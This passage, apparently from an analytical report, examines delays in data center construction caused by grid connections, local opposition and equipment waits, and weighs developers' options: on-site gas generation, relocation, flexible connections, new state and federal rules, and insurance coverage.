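The most widely quoted figures on delay come from Sightline Climate's database of 777 data centers announced since 2024, each larger than 50 MW and together totaling 190 GW. *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) compared their promised opening dates with visible progress. In February, developers were promising at least 16 GW for 2026, across about 140 projects. Only about 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW showed no sign of construction. In 2025, 26% of the expected capacity slipped, and developers pushed back the dates of another 10% of projects. Wang concluded that 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 was likely to be late.

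That forecast has fewer delays than the underlying data suggest. If construction takes at least 12 months, a project that hadn't started by late February couldn't open by December, so 11 of the 16 GW, or 69%, would be late. A delay of 30% to 50% would leave 8 to 11 GW opening on time, more than Sightline could see under construction. The forecast therefore depends on some of the other projects being further along than they appeared or being built unusually fast.

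Even if half of the 16 GW came late, growth in 2026 would still beat 2025 and set a record. Latitude Media (2026), which interviewed Wang, reports that the 16 GW was worldwide and nearly triple what developers had built the year before. Sightline had counted only nine cancellations. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported figures from the same study, crediting them to Currence, Sightline's new name.

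Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis think the figures are badly misleading. They argue that the database gives too much weight to speculative announcements by inexperienced developers, whose projects were never likely to open in 2026. One company announced a 400 MW campus in Texas, with the first phase due in less than a year, while it was still looking for customers and partners. Judging by satellite images, the two largest technology companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. SemiAnalysis's own forecast of what such companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months.

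SemiAnalysis sells forecasts that compete with Sightline's, but its objection is sound because the share of late projects depends heavily on which announcements you count. Wang also told Latitude Media that delays were worst among smaller and newer companies. Sightline's figure gives reason to be cautious about announced dates, but it is a poor measure of how far behind the major builders are.

It is also hard to tell how much of the delay comes from the grid. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe three delayed projects in detail, and a slow grid connection was not the main problem at any of them. The New Jersey campus had late deliveries and slow installation. Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, had trouble with permits, redesigns and weather. An Oracle campus in New Mexico needs a gas pipeline for its own power supply, and SemiAnalysis now expects the campus to get its first power in 2029.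 But counts of late projects can miss some of the grid's effect, because a developer that knows it will wait seven years for power can promise a later opening date and meet it.

Burke predicts that around 50% to 60% of data center projects won't be running within the one to two years that companies hope for, which is a higher estimate than Sightline's. This is a broker's judgment from an interview, not a published count, and Marsh has much the same commercial interest as Howden. The estimate also isn't directly comparable with Sightline's forecast, because it counts projects instead of gigawatts and measures delays against developers' hopes instead of announced dates. It may be low for projects that have only just applied for grid power, since waits average more than four years in the main markets.

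The length of a delay matters as much as the number of late projects. The data firm SynMax told the Financial Times that nearly 40% of US projects due in 2026 were at risk, with major sites likely to miss their deadlines by more than three months, according to Index.vn. A count of late projects would include both one that opens in March instead of December and one that waits six extra years for a power line.

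Local opposition also delays projects. S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026) counted 20 projects delayed or canceled in the months before January. Arshad reports that voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. Knuhtsen and colleagues doubt that local construction bans will have much effect in 2026, because most of the bans cover places with few or no upcoming data centers. But opposition can also delay a project's energy supply. New Mexico refused to let the pipeline for Oracle's campus cross state land, and environmental groups intervened in the federal review.

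## What do developers do when grid power comes late?

According to S&P Global, a developer that can't get grid power in time can wait, build somewhere else or generate electricity on site. Some utilities also offer a flexible connection, which comes earlier if the data center agrees to cut its use when the grid is short of power. Many projects combine these options. A campus might run on its own gas engines for three years, then keep them as backup once the utility finishes the power line.

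### Waiting or moving

Waiting for grid power costs a developer little before construction starts, when it has paid only for land and deposits. Waiting costs far more once the building is finished, and the most when it is full of AI chips. Every month of delay postpones the return on the chips, which are worth far more than the building, according to Rhodium Group's *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (2026). The chips also lose value as manufacturers release better ones.

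Moving to another region can save years if a substation there has spare capacity. A developer that leaves Northern Virginia, where the wait is seven years, for a market near JLL's four-year average might save up to three years, and might save more in a smaller market. But the developer has to find land and get permits again, and it can't move an existing building.

The new site may also be more exposed to natural hazards. According to *Powering the Data Center Boom: Energy Risk and the New Infrastructure Reality* (2026), by the insurance broker Gallagher, developers used to choose sites for their fiber-optic links, land prices and taxes, and avoided places prone to floods or earthquakes. Now they look for power first, which leads some of them to areas with more floods, wildfires and severe storms. They often pay to raise the ground or protect the substation rather than give up a site with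 power.

In a Bloom Energy survey, 61% of developers said on-site power would be their main response to a grid bottleneck, and only 12% said they would relocate. The results appeared in a Bloom-sponsored article in Utility Dive, a trade publication, so they are weak evidence that few developers move.

### Generating power on site

Most planned on-site plants burn natural gas, either in turbines, which work like jet engines, or in piston engines like those in trucks. Fuel cells also run on gas but produce electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. All three need a gas supply, so a developer who avoids waiting for a power line may still have to wait for a pipeline.

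The time developers save by generating their own power depends on the machine. A large turbine takes two to four years to arrive, so it saves at most two years against a four-year wait for the grid, and may save none. Developers therefore buy what they can get sooner. Mural, Pherwani and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Data Centers, and the U.S. Electric Grid*, describe companies installing several inefficient gas engines at one site. Others order single-cycle turbines, which release their hot exhaust. Combined-cycle plants use that heat to make more electricity from the same gas, but they have a backlog of several years.

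In March 2026, only 2 GW of on-site gas generation was running at data centers worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Developers planned another 114 GW, of which about 7.5 GW was under construction. Almost 90% of the projects were in the United States.

In June 2026, S&P Global put the full cost of on-site power at $160 to $170 per megawatt-hour, at least twice what large customers typically pay for grid power. The cost had risen by 30% to 50% in two years as equipment and labor became more expensive. Fuel probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because a new gas plant on the Texas grid would need a price of only $78 to $100, according to a Wood Mackenzie estimate reported in ECD Online's *Is data centre development outpacing the grid?* (2026). A plant on the grid has hundreds of others to back it up, while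 an on-site plant needs spare generators and its own control equipment, which S&P Global includes in its figure.

AI data centers also strain small on-site power plants because their demand can jump or collapse within a second. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause together to exchange results. A large grid can absorb some of these swings, but Wood Mackenzie warns that they can damage on-site engines and turbines. Batteries can smooth the swings, though they may wear out quickly, and the technology to make them respond fast enough is not yet in wide commercial use. Malik (2026) reported in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* that batteries, generators and cooling systems were already malfunctioning or wearing out at some sites.

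Solar and wind supply little of the power developers use while they wait for the grid. BloombergNEF explains that they need more land than gas and can't produce power on demand. A data center drawing a constant 100 MW would need about 400 MW of solar panels to match its use over a year, and large batteries to get through each night. S&P Global reports that the four largest technology companies have contracts for nearly 135 GW of clean energy, but a contract with a distant solar farm doesn't speed up a data center's grid connection.

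Nuclear plants could supply power day and night, and technology companies announced 30 GW of nuclear deals in the two years to June 2026. But Rhodium Group says clean sources that can run at any time are still at an early stage and expensive, so new reactors are unlikely to help a data center due to open in 2028. Most analysts expect on-site generation to be temporary, lasting until the grid catches up, according to S&P Global.

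### Is it worth paying twice as much for power?

A site that draws a constant 100 MW uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. Generating its own power at $165 per megawatt-hour would cost about $145 million a year. If grid power costs half as much, the site pays an extra $72 million a year.

A data center has to earn enough to pay for itself, so the investment gives a rough idea of the revenue lost by waiting. JLL expects companies to add about 100 GW of data centers from 2026 to 2030, with buildings worth $1.2 trillion and computing equipment costing another $1 trillion to $2 trillion. For 100 MW, that is $1.2 billion for the buildings and $1 billion to $2 billion for the equipment. The table assumes that buildings last 20 years and equipment five, and that investors want a return of 10% a year on their original investment.

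| For a 100 MW site | Calculation | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of on-site power | 876,000 MWh × $82.50 | $72 million |
| Revenue needed to pay for the buildings | $60 million for wear + $120 million return | $180 million |
| Revenue needed to pay for the equipment | $200–400 million for wear + $100–200 million return | $300–600 million |
| Revenue lost if the site is finished and equipped | Buildings + equipment | $480–780 million |

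An owner who waits a year for the grid to power a finished site loses roughly seven to eleven times the extra cost of on-site power. An owner who hasn't bought the chips yet still loses $180 million on the empty building, two and a half times the extra cost. On these assumptions, the owner should pay for on-site power if it's available.

The case for on-site power is weaker for a developer that hasn't started building. The developer can invest its money elsewhere in the meantime, so waiting costs it only the profit it would have made above the 10% return. On-site power is then worth buying only if that profit exceeds $72 million a year.

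The calculation also understates the cost of on-site power if the developer needs it for only a short time. S&P Global's price presumably spreads the cost of the plant over many years. A developer that gets a grid connection after two years still has to pay for the rest of the plant, unless it can sell the machines or use them as backup.

### How much would on-site gas add to emissions?

By August 2026, BloombergNEF had tracked 99 planned plants totaling 126 GW. Day and Chediak (2026), in *Data Center Gas Plants to Boost US Power Emissions by 20%*, calculated that the plants would emit about 318 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year if they ran at 60% of full output. The US power industry emitted about 1,485 million tons in 2025.

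In November, BloombergNEF estimated that all the announced plants at US data centers would emit 345 million tons a year, counting all greenhouse gases. That is 23% of the power industry's 2025 emissions, but the same report puts the increase at 10%. The two figures would be consistent if the 10% covers only the emissions beyond what the grid would have produced for the same electricity. A rough calculation supports this reading. Day and Chediak's plants would produce about 660 TWh a year and emit 0.48 tons per megawatt-hour, versus an average of 0.34 tons for US power plants in 2025. Subtracting what the grid would have emitted leaves about 96 million tons, or 6% of the industry's emissions, which is much closer to 10% than to 23%.

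Developers won't build all these plants. If they build only the 15 to 27 GW that the IEA expects by 2030, the plants would emit 38 to 68 million tons a year at Day and Chediak's rate, or about 3% to 5% of the power industry's total, before any subtraction.

BloombergNEF worries more that owners may keep burning gas after the grid connection arrives. Many intend their gas plants to be temporary, but once they have paid for a plant, its fuel and upkeep may cost less than the full price of grid power.

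### Accepting a connection that can be cut

The Nicholas Institute at Duke University argues that connection studies should account for a customer's promise to use less power when the grid is under the most strain. Connecting the customer would then require fewer upgrades, which would save money and time.

Kenyon (2026), in *Flexible Interconnection Studies*, describes what appears to be a 600 MW customer. Grid planners normally require enough spare capacity to survive the failure of any one line or transformer. Under that rule, the grid could guarantee this customer only 350 MW. To get the other 250 MW without upgrades, the customer would have to accept three cuts totaling 1,720 megawatt-hours. If those are all the cuts in a year, the customer would lose 0.03% of the electricity it would use at constant demand.

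Some data centers can make such cuts by postponing work that isn't urgent. EPRI (2026) reports that they may be able to reduce demand by 10% to 40% for 30 minutes to ten hours. It tested this at a London data center in December 2025 and found that service did not suffer. A 40% cut at Kenyon's site would be 240 MW, so a battery or generator would have to cover only the remaining 10 MW in the worst hour.

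Princeton University's ZERO Lab and two energy software firms, Camus Energy and encoord, modeled sites that get part of their power as "firm" service, which the utility guarantees, and the rest on condition that they cut their use when the grid is short. In the model, grid power was available in more than 99% of hours, Latitude Media reports. A 500 MW data center that also brought its own capacity could be fully running in about two years, three to five years sooner than with an ordinary connection, according to Utility Dive.

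The flexible connection also reduced the cost of supplying the data centers. With ordinary connections, each gigawatt of new demand added $764 million to the cost of the power system. Making 20% of the service conditional saved $78 million of that, and having data centers bring their own capacity saved another $326 million. Jesse Jenkins, who leads the ZERO Lab, said in Energy Connects' *Flexible Power Accelerates Data-Center Projects, Princeton Says* that it makes no sense to build a whole power line for a few hours of use a year.

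Even if the cuts shut down the 100 MW site above completely for 1% of the year, or 88 hours, it would lose only $5 million to $8 million in revenue, compared with $72 million for a year of on-site power. The cost could be higher if the cuts come without warning. Tony Lenoir of 451 Research told S&P Global that an AI training run generally has to start over after an outage, which seems too pessimistic because developers routinely save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. Customers may still demand compensation for lost service.

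Wood Mackenzie sees flexible connections as a stopgap. Chris Seiple, its vice chairman for power and renewables, says grid operators expect, and often require, new power lines that will eventually give large customers full service. His colleague Ben Hertz-Shargel warns that some of the rules could undermine the data centers' plans. As Wood Mackenzie understands the rules in PJM and the Southwest Power Pool, a grid region in the central United States, the grid has first claim on the customer's own generators during a shortage. So a 100 MW data center with 60 MW of guaranteed service and a 40 MW gas plant would have to cut its use to 60 MW during a shortage while its own plant supplied other customers.

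Shortages may also be more common than the study suggests. Wood Mackenzie says PJM has commitments to serve 78 GW of data center demand but only 36 GW of accredited capacity on the way. If most new data centers connect early without bringing enough capacity of their own, they will all have to cut their power use in the same hours, and more often.

The study's main finding holds despite these objections. A stopgap that lasts three to five years meets the needs of a developer facing a four-year wait, provided the developer can use its own backup power during the cuts.

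The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, took up the idea on June 18, 2026. It ordered six regional grid operators to justify or revise their connection rules, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. While they build upgrades, the operators have to offer temporary service that they can interrupt. FERC also found that connection studies should take no more than 60 to 90 days. But it declined to require faster connections for flexible customers and left the details to the grid operators, Latitude Media reports.

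### Rules on bringing your own power

Politicians increasingly want data centers to add as much generation as they use. In March 2026, seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a White House pledge to "build, bring, or buy" all the new generation they need and to pay for grid upgrades, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2026). A company can pay for a plant elsewhere on the grid instead of one beside its data center, so it can bring its own power and still stay connected to the grid.

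Delaware made this a legal requirement on August 26, 2026, when Governor Matt Meyer signed House Bill 445. In the Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Matt Meyer Signs Energy Consumer Protection Legislation* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors called Delaware the first state to pass such a law. The main reason for the law was the cost to other customers. The Delaware Division of the Public Advocate's *HB 445* (2026) cites a finding by PJM's independent market monitor that data center growth had already added more than $23 billion to what the region pays power plants to be available.

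Marble (2026) reports in *Delaware General Assembly roundup* that Delaware legislation gives a data center ten years from opening to supply all the power it uses. Some of that power must be renewable, in line with the state's target of 40% by 2035 for utilities, and nuclear energy counts toward the share. The original bill covered sites above 30 MW, required clean generation within Delaware, and barred a data center from connecting until a quarter of its generation was running. Lawmakers later allowed power from nearby states.

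Power shortages could still occur under the law. Data centers can rely partly on other people's power plants for years, and the Delaware House Democrats' *House Passes Bills to Protect Residents from Data Center Energy Costs* (2026) describes the final requirement as covering their annual needs. A company could meet an annual target with solar farms that produce more than it needs at noon, even though they produce nothing at midnight. In an emergency, a companion law, House Bill 233, makes data centers the first customers to lose power unless they supply their own.

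Such rules can shorten the wait only if the state or grid operator offers something in return. In 2025, the governors of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland and Virginia proposed faster connections and permits for data centers that bring their own generation. National Law Review's *Data Centers in the Mid-Atlantic Face a New Legal Frontier* (2025) warned that the plan would need changes to PJM's rules and to federal and state regulation. State law can also be an obstacle. The National Law Review explains that companies can generally own a plant that serves their own site, but they may not be free to buy power from another supplier where one utility controls both generation and delivery. Laws in Ohio and Utah have created ways around this restriction, according to MultiState (2025).

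BloombergNEF reviewed connection policies in 17 markets and concluded that most are too new to judge. It found that requiring data centers to bring their own generation can speed up connections, but that in many parts of the United States new gas plants can meet the requirement. Ireland's rules also encourage gas, but require developers to match 80% of their yearly demand with additional renewable energy.

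Requiring developers to put money at risk is the best-supported measure. After Ohio Power began requiring financial commitments from large customers, its list of requested connections fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. The requirement probably removed many speculative projects, but the drop doesn't prove that the remaining customers get power sooner.

### Insuring late power and private power plants

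Each of these choices changes what can go wrong and who pays for it, which helps explain the insurance gaps Lisay mentions in summarizing Howden's analysis.

A developer can buy delay in start-up insurance, which replaces income lost when a project opens late. It normally pays only if damage covered by the construction policy causes the delay. The developer can claim if a crane drops a transformer and the replacement takes two years, but usually can't if the utility finishes its power line two years late. For the 100 MW site above, the uninsured loss could be $180 million a year for the building alone.

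Long waits for equipment create another gap in insurance coverage. Developers order parts early and store them in other companies' warehouses, where a construction policy may cover only $10 million to $20 million of equipment. On one project, Gallagher had to change the policy because the developer had $130 million of equipment in storage.

Once a data center opens, it can lose income without being damaged, for example if a storm destroys a substation ten miles away or a supplier's gas plant fails. Rosanes (2026), in *Data center business interruption exposure starts outside the building*, reported that an undamaged data center can lose days of operations. Gallagher warns that ordinary business interruption insurance often requires physical damage at the insured site. Non-damage business interruption insurance can fill this gap if the policy names the event that caused the loss. It is less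 likely to cover a long wait for a grid connection, because insurers cover uncertain losses, and a developer in a crowded market should expect a four-year wait.

An operator that generates power on site depends less on the utility but becomes responsible for a power plant. Captive International's *Data centres create complex challenge with hybrid risks* (2026) reports the broker Brown & Brown's analysis of the risks, which include mechanical breakdown, interrupted fuel supplies, battery fires and pollution claims. One accident could also stop both the power plant and the computers. With a grid connection, the utility bears most of the risks of generating and delivering power.

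Insurers usually treat power plants and data centers as separate businesses, with different specialists for each. Brown & Brown says that data centers with their own generation therefore face higher prices and stricter terms, and may struggle to find enough cover. Their size adds to the difficulty, since a single campus can hold $10 billion to $20 billion of property. McDonnell (2026), in *Data centers have an insurance problem*, described skeptical insurers as the latest obstacle for developers, on top of equipment shortages, permitting delays and angry neighbors.

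Higher premiums are unlikely to change the decision for a finished site. In the 100 MW example, leaving even an empty building idle would be cheaper only if insurance cost over $100 million more a year. It could matter much more if insurers refused to cover a project, because lenders generally require insurance before providing finance.
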